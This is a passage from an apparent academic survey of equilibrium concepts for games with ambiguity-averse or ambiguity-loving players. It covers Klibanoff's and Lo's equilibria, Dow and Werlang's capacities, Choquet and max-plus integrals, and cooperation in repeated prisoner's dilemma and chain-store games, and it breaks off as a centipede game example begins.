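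Whether randomizing protects player 1 depends on the order of events. If player 2's action is already fixed when she randomizes, the mixture averages her payoffs against that action and protects her. If she randomizes first, she only selects at random which gamble she faces. Kelsey, Grant and Eichberger (2015), in *Randomization and dynamic consistency*, show that a dynamically consistent person is indifferent to randomizing in advance. Lo suggests that players in his own equilibrium and Klibanoff's see themselves as moving last, while players in James Dow and Sérgio Werlang's equilibrium, which allows only pure strategies, see themselves as moving first. He finds no compelling theoretical case for either view. In many experiments, subjects must submit a definite action, so they must resolve any private randomization before submitting it. Calford (2016), in *Mixed Strategies in Games with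 Ambiguity Averse Agents*, shows that for a broad class of maximin preferences one can model this kind of randomization without changing the pure-strategy equilibria.

Randomizing may also hedge only partially against uncertainty. *Mixed strategies and preference for randomization in games with ambiguity averse agents* (Calford 2020) gives an example in which Rowena and Colin have forgotten where they agreed to meet. Rowena gets 6 if they both go to her favourite place, 3 if they both go to his, and 0 if they miss each other. If Colin phones her, she gets 2. She can also phone him, which gives her a fixed amount x below 2. Going to her favourite place with probability 1/3 and to his with probability 2/3 has an expected payoff of 2 whatever Colin does, so she never phones if she believes that randomizing fully protects her. But if her favourite place requires a cocktail dress, she must randomize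 before she gets dressed, and afterwards she again faces uncertainty about what Colin will do. Calford gives the mixture a value of 2δ under complete uncertainty, where δ runs from 0 for no protection to 1 for full protection. Rowena phones if x is greater than 2δ. In two earlier experiments, about 30 per cent of subjects made choices inconsistent with δ = 1, assuming they were risk neutral.

*Randomize at Your Own Risk* (Baillon, Halevy and Li, 2022) tested Raiffa's argument more directly, on more than 400 subjects. Each could bet on a bag with one red and one blue chip or, for a slightly larger prize, on a bag with an unknown mixture. When subjects made only one choice, about half gave up the larger prize to avoid the unknown bag. When they chose for both colours and a die determined which choice counted, only 25 to 29 per cent consistently gave it up. About half of the ambiguity-averse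 subjects therefore behaved as if the die hedged their bets, whether it was rolled before or after the draw. In a follow-up, the experimenters filled the unknown bag only after subjects had chosen, which should have made a mental coin toss useless. Behaviour did not change, so subjects had probably not been tossing mental coins. This is poor support for strict mixing in games, where players usually have to randomize for themselves.

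### Doubt about a dominated strategy

Klibanoff's players may also choose actions that common knowledge of rationality rules out. In his game with the −100 payoff, U strictly dominates D for player 1, and (U, R) is the only rationalizable outcome. If player 1 plays D with probability d, player 2 expects 4d from L and 2 − 102d from R, so L is better when d exceeds 1/53.

Klibanoff states that (U, L) becomes an equilibrium with uncertainty aversion as soon as one of player 2's distributions gives D a weight of at least 1/53. This is not quite correct under his own definition. Player 1 plays U, so condition 2 requires player 2's belief set to include d = 0. Let the set run from 0 to e, with e above 1/53. L then guarantees him only 0, its payoff against U. If he plays L with probability y, he expects

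4dy + (1 − y)(2 − 102d) = 2(1 − y) + (106y − 102)d.

The term in d is zero at y = 102/106 = 51/53, where he expects 4/53 whatever player 1 does. He expects less than this at d = e if y is lower, and at d = 0 if y is higher. His unique best choice is therefore to play L with probability 51/53, or about 96 per cent. The pair (U, L) is an equilibrium only if player 2 cannot mix and e is at least 1/51, the value at which the guarantee from R falls to 0.

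Klibanoff's main point still holds after the correction, since player 2 almost always plays an action that is not rationalizable. Player 1 in fact plays U, so player 2's expected payoff is 4/53, or about 0.08, when R would have given him 2. Player 2's doubt raises player 1's expected payoff from 1 to about 2.92.

If the players' rationality is common knowledge, this result is unreasonable. Klibanoff therefore proposes a refinement, equilibrium with uncertainty aversion and rationalizable beliefs, which also requires that belief sets give no weight to strategies eliminated by repeatedly deleting strictly dominated strategies. Player 2 must then be certain that player 1 plays U, so he plays R. Klibanoff proves that maximin players who can mix have the same rationalizable strategies as expected-utility players, so the refinement uses the standard deletion procedure.

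The refinement still allows outcomes that are not Nash equilibria. Suppose that in the battle of the sexes, D gives player 1 and L gives player 2 a payoff of 1 whatever the other player does, with the other payoffs unchanged. No strategy is dominated, and with wide belief sets both players choose the safe option, so the outcome is (D, L). This is not a Nash equilibrium, because player 1 would switch to U if she knew that player 2 was playing L.

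### Lo's beliefs equilibrium

Lo wanted a concept that differs from Nash equilibrium only in the players' attitude to uncertainty. His beliefs equilibrium is a list of belief sets B_i, one for each player i. For any two players i and j, every distribution in B_j must imply a mixed strategy for i that is a maximin reply to B_i. Player j is therefore sure that i will use a maximin reply, but may be unsure which one.

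The battle of the sexes shows how much stronger this is. Under Klibanoff's concept, with or without the refinement, both players can be completely uncertain about each other and hedge, but under Lo's they cannot. If player 2 knows that player 1 is rational and that she has no idea what he will do, he can work out that she plays U with probability 1/3. R then gives him an expected payoff of 4/3, twice what his hedge guarantees, so he plays R. Player 1 can follow the same reasoning, so she should expect R and play D.

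If a player has only one best reply in a beliefs equilibrium, the other players know exactly which strategy that player will use. Therefore, in a game with two players and two actions each, at most one player can strictly prefer to mix. A strictly preferred mixture is the only best reply in such a game, so if both players had one, each would know the other's exact mixture and have no reason to hedge.

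In two-player games, every beliefs equilibrium also contains a Nash equilibrium. By a minimax theorem, B_i includes a distribution b_i against which player i's best strategy earns no more than player i can guarantee across all of B_i. Any maximin reply to B_i is therefore an ordinary best reply to b_i. The definition requires b_i to be one of the other player's maximin replies, so b_1 and b_2 are best replies to each other. An observer who saw only the players' actions in one game therefore could not tell them from Bayesians. Lo also shows that if repeated deletion of dominated strategies leaves one outcome, as in the game with the −100, each belief set must contain a single distribution.

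Three-player games can be different. Lo modifies the prisoner's dilemma by adding a player who chooses X or Y and does not care about the result. The following payoffs satisfy his conditions. Players 1 and 2 each get 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a cooperator who meets a defector gets 0. If player 1 defects against a cooperator, he gets 10 under X and 0 under Y, while player 2 gets 0 under X and 10 under Y for doing the same. If both give X the same probability λ, defecting against a cooperator has an expected payoff of 10λ for player 1 and 10(1 − λ) for player 2. These sum to 10, so at least one exceeds 4, and both players defect in every Nash equilibrium. Suppose instead that both believe only that λ lies between 0.3 and 0.7. Defecting against a cooperator then guarantees each player an expected payoff of only 3, because the worst case is λ = 0.3 for player 1 and λ = 0.7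 for player 2, so both cooperate and get 4.

### What the players must know

Lo proves that the players' belief sets form a beliefs equilibrium if everyone knows the others' payoffs, belief sets and rationality. These conditions closely resemble those of Aumann and Brandenburger for Nash equilibrium in two-player games. Klibanoff's basic equilibrium concept does not require this knowledge. Lo shows that two players satisfy Klibanoff's concept if each is rational and treats everything their information does not rule out as completely uncertain.

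Lo considers it a weakness that, in any game, Klibanoff's concept allows both players to think the other might do anything and so play maximin, as if they faced a lottery machine rather than a person with interests. Klibanoff replies that his definition can represent anything from complete ignorance to common knowledge of beliefs, and that the modeller can narrow the belief sets to suit the situation.

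The better objection to Lo's concept is that it assumes players know each other's belief sets. A player who cannot say how likely her opponent is to choose L will seldom know exactly which distributions he considers possible for her own play. Klibanoff's refinement avoids this problem, since it assumes common knowledge of payoffs and rationality but no knowledge of anyone's belief set. It also excludes some rationalizable outcomes. In the original battle of the sexes, (U, R) is rationalizable because each player may expect the other to give way. The refinement rules it out because player 1 plays U for certain only if every distribution in her set gives L at least 1/3, and such a set cannot contain player 2's actual strategy, R.

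### Many equilibria

The price of this flexibility is a large number of equilibria. Every Nash equilibrium is an equilibrium with uncertainty aversion, and so is every combination of maximin strategies. A game can therefore have a unique one only if its only Nash equilibrium consists of each player's only maximin strategy. Even that is not enough, as another of Klibanoff's games shows:

| | X | Y | Z |
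|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1, 2 | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **B** | 1, 2 | 3, 3 | 3, 1 |
| **C** | 2, 2 | 4, 1 | 2, 1 |

The unique Nash equilibrium is (C, X), which is also the maximin outcome and gives both players 2. But suppose player 1 believes only that player 2 won't play X, and player 2 believes only that player 1 won't play C. B then guarantees player 1 a payoff of 3, and Y guarantees player 2 the same. (B, Y) is an equilibrium with uncertainty aversion, and both players do better than in the Nash equilibrium. The payoffs don't explain why the players would rule out X and C.

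In the coordination game, any pair of strategies can be an equilibrium with suitable belief sets if both players give their first action a probability of at least 1/3, or both give it at most 1/3. These pairs make up five-ninths of all possible pairs. Most of them require a belief set that ends exactly at 1/3, where the player is indifferent between many mixtures. If no belief set ends there, only the three Nash equilibria remain.

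Ties create further equilibria. Suppose U gives player 1 a payoff of 1 against L and 0 against R, while D always gives her 0. If her belief set includes the distribution that puts probability 1 on R, both actions guarantee her only 0, so maximin allows her to play D even though she thinks L is possible. Klibanoff considers this unreasonable and breaks such ties by adding smaller belief sets inside the first one. Player 1 then plays U unless she is certain of R.

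He responds to the general problem by saying that an analyst should use whatever is known about the players' beliefs. Without that information, an analyst who can choose the belief sets after seeing the outcome can explain too many outcomes. He suggests an experiment that varies how much subjects know about their opponents, for instance by showing or withholding a record of the opponents' past games, or by letting the players meet. If subjects chose safer actions when they knew less, that would support the concept.

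## Equilibrium when players' beliefs are non-additive

Klibanoff and Lo represent a player's uncertainty with a set of distributions. Dow and Werlang (1994), in *Nash Equilibrium under Knightian Uncertainty*, instead give each player a single capacity, a measure of belief whose weights need not sum to one. Player 1 might give L a weight of 0.5 and R a weight of 0.3, and leave the other 0.2 unassigned because she does not know how to divide it between them.

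### Capacities and the Choquet integral

A capacity ν assigns every set of opponents' actions a number from 0 to 1. The empty set gets 0, the set of all actions gets 1, and adding actions to a set never lowers its number. Unlike a probability distribution, a capacity need not be additive, so the number for a set can differ from the sum of the numbers for its members.

An ordinary expected payoff requires weights that sum to one. The Choquet integral produces such weights by ranking the outcomes. Let x₁ > x₂ > … > xₙ be the payoffs a strategy can bring, and let A_k be the set of opponents' actions against which it pays at least x_k. Its Choquet expected payoff is

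x₁ν(A₁) + x₂[ν(A₂) − ν(A₁)] + … + xₙ[1 − ν(Aₙ₋₁)].

In the coordination game, if ν(L) = 0.5 and ν(R) = 0.3, player 1's two actions are worth:

- U: 2 × 0.5 + 0 × (1 − 0.5) = 1
- D: 1 × 0.3 + 0 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.3

The unassigned 0.2 counts towards the worse outcome of each action, so it goes to R when she evaluates U and to L when she evaluates D.

Maximin gives the same values. The core of a capacity is the set of distributions that give every set of actions at least its capacity. Here it contains the distributions in which the probability q of L lies between 0.5 and 0.7. Over this range, the lowest value of 2q is 1 and the lowest value of 1 − q is 0.3. David Schmeidler, who axiomatized Choquet expected utility in 1989, showed that the Choquet expected payoff equals the lowest expected payoff over the core whenever the capacity is convex, which means that

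ν(A ∪ B) + ν(A ∩ B) ≥ ν(A) + ν(B) for all sets A and B.

If the opponent has two actions, this only requires their weights to sum to at most one. Any belief set in which q ranges from a to b then corresponds to a capacity with weights a on L and 1 − b on R, so the two models coincide.

With three or more actions, some belief sets have no equivalent capacity. Suppose a player knows only that X and Y are equally likely, while Z may have any probability. A strategy that pays 1 against X, −1 against Y and 0 against Z has an expected payoff of 0 under every such belief. A capacity can represent that X and Y each have a probability of at most 1/2, but not that they are equally likely. Its core includes the distribution that gives Y and Z half each, so the strategy's Choquet expected payoff is −1/2.

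### Dow and Werlang's definition

Dow and Werlang consider two players with finitely many actions. Their equilibrium has four parts:

1. Each player has a convex capacity over the other's actions.
2. Each player's best replies are the pure actions with the highest Choquet expected payoff. Players do not mix.
3. A support of a capacity is a set of actions whose complement has capacity zero, and from which one cannot remove any action without losing this property.
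4. A pair of capacities is a Nash equilibrium under uncertainty if each has a support that contains only best replies of the player it describes.

The equilibrium is therefore a pair of beliefs, and if both capacities are additive, those beliefs form an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

Simple capacities are the easiest to use. A player starts with a distribution π, multiplies its probabilities by a degree of confidence γ, and leaves 1 − γ unassigned. An action is then worth γ times its expected payoff under π plus (1 − γ) times its lowest payoff. Maximin gives the same value under ε-contamination with ε = 1 − γ.

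Dow and Werlang prove that an equilibrium exists for any degree of uncertainty aversion. Eichberger and Kelsey (1994), in *Non-additive beliefs and game theory*, give a short proof for simple capacities and any number of players. They add (1 − γ)m(s)/γ to all of a player's payoffs from action s, where m(s) is the lowest payoff that s can bring that player. The altered game has a Nash equilibrium, possibly in mixed strategies. If each player's capacity is γ times the others' equilibrium probabilities, the Choquet expected payoff of every action is γ times its expected payoff in the altered game, so the same actions maximize both.

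In the coordination game, the lowest payoff of every action is 0, so this procedure leaves the game unchanged. With simple capacities, the equilibria are the three Nash equilibria at every positive level of confidence. Klibanoff's players hedge once their doubts are large enough, but Dow and Werlang's players cannot hedge.

Doubt matters more when the lowest payoffs differ. Dow and Werlang show by example that players may choose maximin actions that are not rationalizable. This can also happen in Klibanoff's game with the −100. Suppose player 2's capacity gives U a weight of 1 − ε and D a weight of 0. Because R risks the −100 and he cannot mix, he plays L once ε exceeds 1/51, which is also the threshold for Klibanoff's players when they cannot mix. The support of his capacity is {U}, and U is player 1's best reply to any belief. If player 1 expects L, (U, L) is an equilibrium, although R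 is player 2's only rationalizable action.

Player 2 expects only U, but his payoff against D determines his choice. Eichberger and Kelsey interpret actions outside the support as ones that a player considers unlikely but cannot rule out, perhaps because he doubts his opponent's rationality.

Rothe (2010), in *Uncertainty aversion and equilibrium in normal form games*, builds this doubt into the definition. Player 2 believes with probability 1 − ε that player 1 is rational and plays her equilibrium strategy σ₁. With probability ε she is not rational, and he then has no idea what she will do and assumes the worst. He chooses the action s₂ that maximizes

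(1 − ε)u₂(σ₁, s₂) + ε min u₂(s₁, s₂),

where the minimum is over player 1's actions s₁. This equals the Choquet expected payoff for a simple capacity with γ = 1 − ε. If two players have the same ε, Rothe's concept therefore predicts the same play as Dow and Werlang's does with simple capacities, but without requiring a definition of support. Rothe also shows that rational players never use strictly dominated strategies, but that one cannot repeat the deletion. In the game with the −100, player 1 never plays D, but player 2 cannot delete D and then reject L, because an irrational opponent might still play D.

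Eichberger and Kelsey point out that a little doubt can also eliminate implausible Nash equilibria. Suppose U always gives player 1 a payoff of 1, while D gives her 1 against R and 0 against L. In a Nash equilibrium, she can play D if player 2 plays R. But if she expects R with any confidence below 1, D is worth less than 1 and she plays U. Eichberger and Kelsey (2000), in *Non-additive beliefs and strategic equilibria*, show that when confidence is low enough, players always use maximin strategies in equilibrium.

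### Which actions does a player expect?

Only the support links beliefs to play in this definition, so a small change in how the support is defined can change the predictions completely. In the game with the −100, suppose we define the support as the smallest set with capacity one, rather than the smallest set whose complement has capacity zero. Player 2 gives U a weight below one, so his support becomes {U, D}. D is never a best reply, so (U, L) is no longer an equilibrium.

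For a convex capacity, this stricter support contains every action that has positive probability under some distribution in the core. Eichberger and Kelsey (2013), in *Optimism and Pessimism in Games*, report that equilibria based on it differ little from Nash equilibria, so it is unsuitable if ambiguity is meant to change play. An early draft by Dow and Werlang (1992) contained two definitions of equilibrium, only one of which allowed maximin play that is not rationalizable.

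The definition that Dow and Werlang kept has a different problem, because a capacity can have several supports. Take the coordination game with a safe action from the previous section:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **D** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

If both players are completely uncertain, each individual action has capacity zero, and they choose (D, R) because it guarantees each of them 7. Player 1's capacity assigns zero to both L and R, so {L} and {R} are both supports. Since R is a best reply for player 2, and the same reasoning applies to {D} in player 2's case, (D, R) is an equilibrium under Dow and Werlang's definition, even though player 1's beliefs do not favour {R} over {L}.

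This also makes it hard to say what the player knows. If she knows an event whenever its complement has capacity zero, she knows that player 2 will play L and knows that he will play R, but does not know that he will play both, which is impossible. Dow and Werlang (1993) acknowledge that players in their model lack logical omniscience, meaning that they do not always know what follows from what they know.

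Marinacci (2000), in *Ambiguous games*, defines the support as the set of actions with positive capacity, which is always unique. Under complete uncertainty this set is empty, so requiring it to contain only best replies has no effect. Eichberger and Kelsey define the support of a convex capacity as the set of actions that have positive probability under every distribution in the core. They prove that this set is the same as Marinacci's, and that it equals Dow and Werlang's support whenever Dow and Werlang's is unique. They also require it to be non-empty, so complete uncertainty cannot be part of an equilibrium in their theory. If player 1 gives R even a small positive weight and L none, the support is {R} under all three definitions.

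The choice of support also affects existence. Dow and Werlang's theorem assumes that the unassigned weight, 1 − ν(A) − ν(not A), is the same for every event A except the empty set and the set of all actions. In *Ambiguous games*, Marinacci adds a separate description of ambiguity to the game and proves existence without requiring ambiguity to be constant across events. In *Nash Equilibrium under Knightian Uncertainty*, Coimbra-Lisboa sets out to extend Dow and Werlang's theorem to ambiguity that varies across events while keeping their definition of support.

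### Adding optimism

Some people like ambiguity. Eichberger and Kelsey cite an experiment on games by Asen Ivanov in which more subjects were ambiguity-loving than ambiguity-averse. Their own concept, equilibrium under ambiguity, allows both attitudes. It starts from a convex capacity μ, which describes the player's beliefs, and values a strategy at

α × (lowest expected payoff over the core of μ) + (1 − α) × (highest expected payoff over the core of μ).

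The parameter α measures pessimism. At α = 1 the player uses maximin, and at α = 0 she considers only the best case. The formula is itself a Choquet integral, taken with respect to an average of μ and its dual. The dual assigns each event one minus the weight μ assigns to its complement.

In the most useful special case, a player has a distribution π in mind but doubts it to a degree δ. The player then values a strategy at (1 − δ) times its expected payoff under π, plus δα times its lowest payoff and δ(1 − α) times its highest.

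An equilibrium under ambiguity is a list of such capacities, one for each player, whose supports are non-empty and contain only best replies. But even a little optimism gives every action a positive weight, so Marinacci's support would contain all of them. Eichberger and Kelsey therefore take the support from μ alone. Suppose player 1 in the game above expects R, with δ = 0.2 and α = 0.6. Her combined capacity gives L a weight of 0.08 and R a weight of 0.88, which is the last row here:

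| Weights on L and R | Dow and Werlang | Marinacci | Eichberger and Kelsey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | {L} or {R} | empty | empty |
| 0 and 0.8 | {R} | {R} | {R} |
| 0.08 and 0.88 | {L, R} | {L, R} | {R} |

D is worth 7.08 to player 1, and U is worth only 0.72. If player 2 has matching beliefs, (D, R) is an equilibrium under ambiguity. It is not an equilibrium under the other two supports, because L is not a best reply for player 2.

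This solution requires the modeller to separate beliefs from attitudes, and choices do not always reveal the difference. A pure pessimist who thinks that L has a probability between 0.08 and 0.12 has the same combined capacity, and so would make the same choices in this game. Yet for this pessimist Eichberger and Kelsey's support is {L, R}, and (D, R) is no longer an equilibrium. Eichberger and Kelsey acknowledge that preferences determine the combined capacity but not always its division into μ and α. The problem arises here because L is one of only two actions, so it is always either the best or the worst case. With a third action, L could fall in between, and then the pessimist would still give it some weight but the player who expects only R would give it none.

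### Games with strategic complements

In games with strategic complementarity, such as price competition, each player has more to gain from raising their own strategy when the others raise theirs. Eichberger and Kelsey study games of this kind in which each player also benefits when the others choose higher strategies. An optimistic player therefore gives more weight to high strategies by the others, which strengthens the player's own incentive to choose a high one.

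They prove that if one player becomes more pessimistic, the strategies in the highest and the lowest equilibrium fall or stay the same. The theorem assumes that each player cares only about some aggregate of the others' strategies, such as their total effort, and it holds fixed the bounds on how much ambiguity players perceive. When ambiguity itself grows, players respond less to what they expect the others to do, and a game with several equilibria can be left with only one. With enough pessimism, this equilibrium is no higher than the lowest Nash equilibrium, and with enough optimism it is no lower than the highest.

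Dominiak and Eichberger (2016), in *Equilibrium under Ambiguity (EUA) for Belief Functions*, illustrate these effects with a game. Two players each choose an effort of 1, 2 or 3, and each gets twice the lower effort minus their own effort. Any pair of equal efforts is a Nash equilibrium.

Suppose each player expects the other to choose effort e, with ambiguity δ and pessimism α. Raising effort by one unit lowers a player's payoff by 1 and adds 2 if the other player's effort is at least as high. Up to e, the player puts only the pessimistic weight δα on the other's effort being too low, so the net gain is 2(1 − δα) − 1. Above e, the player puts only the optimistic weight δ(1 − α) on the other's effort being high enough, so the net gain is 2δ(1 − α) − 1. All three equilibria therefore remain if δα and δ(1 − α) are both below 1/2. If δα is above 1/2, both players choose 1, and if δ(1 − α) is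 above 1/2, both choose 3. With δ = 0.8, they choose 1 when α is above 0.625 and 3 when it is below 0.375.

Dominiak and Eichberger also allow doubts about particular events. They use belief functions, which are convex capacities built by distributing a total weight of one over sets of actions. Weight on {2, 3} means the player has reason to expect an effort of 2 or 3 but cannot say which. Suppose both players are pure pessimists and this set has a weight w above 1/2, with the rest on single efforts. Effort 2 is worth at least 2w, which exceeds the payoff of 1 from effort 1. It is also better than effort 3, because the pessimist evaluates the set {2, 3} as if the other player would choose 2. Both players therefore choose 2. But this prediction depends on the weights on such sets, which the modeller sets in advance and needs a good reason for choosing.

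### More than two players

With three or more players, a capacity describes beliefs about combinations of the others' actions. The definition of equilibrium does not require a player to believe that the others choose independently, or two players to agree about a third. In Aumann and Brandenburger's example, Matt thinks that two other players, who choose heads or tails independently, will match with probability 3/4. His beliefs are additive, and they can be part of an equilibrium under ambiguity because the other two players are indifferent between heads and tails, so every combination he expects consists of best replies. As Eichberger and Kelsey point out, an equilibrium under ambiguity with additive beliefs is therefore not always a Nash equilibrium when there are more than two players.

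One could require independent beliefs, but capacities allow several definitions of independence. Suppose Matt gives heads and tails a weight of 0.4 each for both coins. Three ways of combining these beliefs all give two heads a weight of 0.16, but they disagree about the event that the coins match:

- The lowest probability of a match, if the coins are independent and each shows heads with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, is 0.48.
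- If Matt first evaluates the second coin for each face of the first, a match has a weight of 0.4 either way, and so 0.4 overall.
- The Möbius product puts each coin's unassigned 0.2 on the set {heads, tails} and multiplies the weights of sets. Only two heads and two tails then count as evidence for a match, which gives 0.32.

If beliefs were additive, the weights on single combinations of strategies would determine the weight on any set of combinations. Eichberger and Kelsey suggest the Möbius product as one possible concept of independence, and Dominiak and Eichberger consider it a natural one for belief functions. Dominiak and Eichberger prove that equilibria under ambiguity exist in finite games with any number of players, including optimistic ones, whereas Eichberger and Kelsey had proved existence only for games with strategic complements. A concept of independence is also necessary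 to recover Nash equilibrium as ambiguity disappears. Eichberger and Kelsey show that a sequence of equilibria then converges to a Nash equilibrium if the players' beliefs are independent and consistent with one another.

### Infinitely many strategies

Dow and Werlang, Marinacci, and Eichberger and Kelsey assume finite strategy sets. Radul (2026), in *Equilibrium for Max-Plus Payoff*, proves that an equilibrium exists for any finite number of players when strategy sets are compact (for example, all prices from 0 to 1) and payoffs are continuous. Beliefs must assign capacity zero to everything outside the others' best replies, a condition that resembles Dow and Werlang's.

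But Radul replaces the Choquet integral with the max-plus integral, which takes the highest value of

t + ln ν(payoff is at least t)

over all payoff levels t. In the coordination game with weights of 0.5 on L and 0.3 on R, U is worth 2 + ln 0.5, or about 1.31. D is worth 0, because 1 + ln 0.3 is negative and she is certain to get at least 0.

The equilibrium beliefs in the proof come from possibility capacities. In these, the weight of a set is the largest weight among its members, and at least one action has weight one. The weight of a combination of actions by different players is the smallest weight among those actions, which gives one answer to the independence problem. With such beliefs, the value of a strategy is its best payoff after a deduction for implausibility. This rule is optimistic, so the theorem does not extend Dow and Werlang's existence result for cautious players to infinite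 games.

The ranking given by the max-plus integral also depends on the units of payoff. A certain payoff of 1 is better than a bet that pays 2 with capacity 0.3 and otherwise 0, since the bet is worth 2 + ln 0.3, or about 0.80. If all payoffs double, the bet is worth about 2.80 and the certain payoff only 2. Choquet expected utility avoids this problem because its ranking stays the same when every payoff is multiplied by the same positive number.

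Radul also compares this equilibrium with one in which players choose capacities as their strategies, much as they choose mixed strategies in an ordinary game. In two-player games with possibility capacities, every equilibrium under uncertainty is also a Nash equilibrium of this kind, but the converse fails. Whether the result holds for all capacities is an open problem.

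## Repeated and sequential games under Knightian uncertainty

When players move more than once, a strategy specifies an action for every situation in which the player might have to move. The standard way to solve such games is backward induction, which starts with the last move and works back to the first. This method can fail when players face Knightian uncertainty.

### The twice-repeated prisoner's dilemma

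Suppose two players play the game below twice. They see each other's first choice before they choose again, and each adds up the payoffs from both rounds.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In any one round, a player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does. The second round is the last, so both defect in it regardless of what happened before. Each can foresee this in the first round, so neither expects cooperation now to bring cooperation later. They therefore defect in both rounds and get 2 each in total, although they would get 6 each by cooperating in both.

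Dow and Werlang showed that this argument can fail in their equilibrium, and that players may cooperate in the first round and defect in the second. Rothe (2011), in *Uncertainty aversion and equilibrium in extensive games*, describes the belief behind the result: each player thinks the other will cooperate in the second round if and only if she cooperates in the first.

The following numerical example satisfies Dow and Werlang's definition. The table gives player 1's total payoff from two plans against four of player 2's strategies.

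| Player 2's strategy | Player 1 cooperates, then defects | Player 1 defects twice |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, then defect whatever happens | 3 + 1 = 4 | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| Cooperate, then copy player 1's first move (tit-for-tat) | 3 + 4 = 7 | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| Defect, then copy player 1's first move | 0 + 4 = 4 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Defect twice | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

Let player 1's capacity be a belief function that puts a weight of 0.4 on the first strategy alone, 0.5 on the set of the first three, and 0.1 on the set of all his strategies. For each set she assumes the worst case:

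- Cooperating and then defecting is worth 0.4 × 4 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.7.
- Defecting twice is worth 0.4 × 5 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.1 × 2 = 3.2.

Her other plans are worth less than 3.7, so she cooperates and then defects. Every set with positive weight contains "cooperate, then defect whatever happens", so the support of her capacity consists of this strategy alone. If player 2's beliefs mirror hers, this strategy is also his best reply, and the two capacities form an equilibrium in which each player gets 4.

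Both players still defect in the last round, and each expects the other to do so whatever happens. But it does not follow from this expectation that the first move cannot affect the second. Player 1 gives a weight of only 0.4 to the strategy she expects, so her choice also depends on strategies outside the support. If she defects, the worst case she considers is an opponent who would have rewarded her for cooperating. Rothe argues that such players know that their opponents maximize Choquet expected utility but do not work out what their opponents will therefore do. Dow and Werlang acknowledge this lack of logical omniscience.

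To cooperate first, player 1 needs to put a weight of more than 1/3 on a set of strategies that includes copying but excludes defecting twice. General doubt is not enough, because if she moves the 0.5 to the set of all strategies, she has a simple capacity. Cooperating first is then worth 2.2 and defecting twice is worth 3.2, and the difference stays at 1 however confident she is. The definition of equilibrium permits the belief she needs but does not justify it.

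### Reputation as a rival explanation

The best-known explanation of cooperation in finitely repeated games comes from David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson (1982). Their players have ordinary probabilities but think the opponent might be a different type, for example one who always plays tit-for-tat. In the game above, player 1 gives up one unit by cooperating first, whatever player 2's type, and gains three if player 2 plays tit-for-tat, so she cooperates if the probability of this is above 1/3. In longer games a much smaller probability can be enough, because a rational player has a reason to imitate tit-for-tat to keep the other player cooperating.

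The two explanations rely on different opponents. A pessimist ignores friendly strategies such as tit-for-tat. Removing tit-for-tat from player 1's set in the example changes nothing, because it never gives her the lowest payoff. What matters to her is the opponent who defects first and then copies. Rothe (1999), in *Rationality, Uncertainty Aversion and Equilibrium Concepts in Normal and Extensive Form Games*, reports that Dow and Werlang drew the same contrast, with only harmful types entering the calculations of uncertainty-averse players.

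Eichberger, Grant and Kelsey (2017), in *Ambiguity and the Centipede Game*, raise two objections to the reputation approach. First, if irrational types exist, two of them should sometimes meet, and experimenters should see the result in their data. Second, some irrational type can justify almost any behaviour, and for most games the theory gives no guidance on which type to assume. The second objection applies equally to the belief in the example, since somebody has to decide that copying deserves special weight.

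Cox, Jones and colleagues (2015) also tested the reputation account directly in *Revealed Reputations in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners’ Dilemma*, by showing first movers how their opponents had behaved in an earlier experiment. This removed the opportunity to build a reputation, but cooperation rose. Cooperative histories increased trust, while uncooperative ones did not reduce it. These results count against a simple reputation account, though they do not show that ambiguity is the better explanation.

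### Does the result depend on the strategic form?

Dow and Werlang analyse the repeated game in strategic form, as if each player chose a complete plan at the start. Cooperation might disappear if players had to choose well at every point in the game. Rothe's perfect Choquet equilibrium imposes this requirement by applying his strategic-form concept at every move. The player expects equilibrium play if the opponent is rational and the worst if the opponent is non-rational, which has probability ε.

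Players revise ε as the game proceeds. If a rational opponent would take some action with probability p, then after seeing it the player's doubt becomes

ε / (ε + (1 − ε)p).

This is Bayes' rule for someone who assumes that a non-rational opponent was certain to take that action. If p is zero, the doubt rises to 1.

Rothe illustrates this with a game in which player 2 can end play and get 4, or continue to a stage that gives him at most 3. If he continues, player 1 chooses between B, which gives her 0, and T, which gives her 1 if he plays L and −99 if he plays R. L strictly dominates R for him. Subgame perfection requires equilibrium play in every part of the game that forms a game of its own, so under it she trusts him to play L and chooses T. But a rational player 2 would never have continued, so she has no reason to expect L, and in Rothe's equilibrium she plays B.

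If ending the game gives player 2 only 2, a rational player 2 must sometimes continue. If he never did, player 1 would take continuing as proof that he was not rational and would play B, so he could get 3 by continuing. When ε is 0.1 per cent, player 2 continues about 10 per cent of the time, and player 1 chooses T and B equally often.

In the twice-repeated prisoner's dilemma, players defect in both rounds of a perfect Choquet equilibrium. A rational opponent will defect in the second round, and the worst a non-rational one can do is also defect, so the first move again has no effect on the second. But Rothe shows that players cooperate if they believe a non-rational opponent would defect first and then copy their first move. With the payoffs above, this requires ε to exceed 1/3. They do so even though they choose optimally at every move and correctly predict what rational opponents do.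 The strategic form therefore matters less than the particular doubt about copying, which Rothe considers as hard to justify as the irrational types of Kreps and his co-authors.

*A notion of subgame perfect Nash equilibrium under knightian uncertainty* (2000) builds an equilibrium for two players by working back from the end of the game, and proves that it is also an equilibrium in Dow and Werlang's sense. Players can still cooperate in the early rounds of a finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma.

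The same paper covers the chain-store game. A store has branches in several towns, and in each town a rival decides whether to enter. Once a rival has entered, the store does better by sharing the market than by starting a price war. By backward induction, the store shares the market in the last town and therefore in every earlier one, so every rival enters. Reinhard Selten called this a paradox because a sensible store would surely fight the first few rivals to deter the rest.

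The paper uses Knightian uncertainty to explain how a store can deter entry even when it faces only one rival. Suppose that entering pays the rival 2 if the store shares the market and −6 if it fights, and that staying out pays 0. If the rival doubts to degree ε that the store will share, and assumes the worst, it values entry at 2 − 8ε and stays out when ε is above 1/4. The store deters entry without a reputation for fighting, even though it would have shared the market if the rival had entered.

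### The centipede game

In the centipede game, two players take turns to stop or continue. Eichberger and colleagues use a version with coins on a table. A player can take a two-pound coin, which ends the game, or take two one-pound coins and give one to the other player. With four moves the payoffs are:
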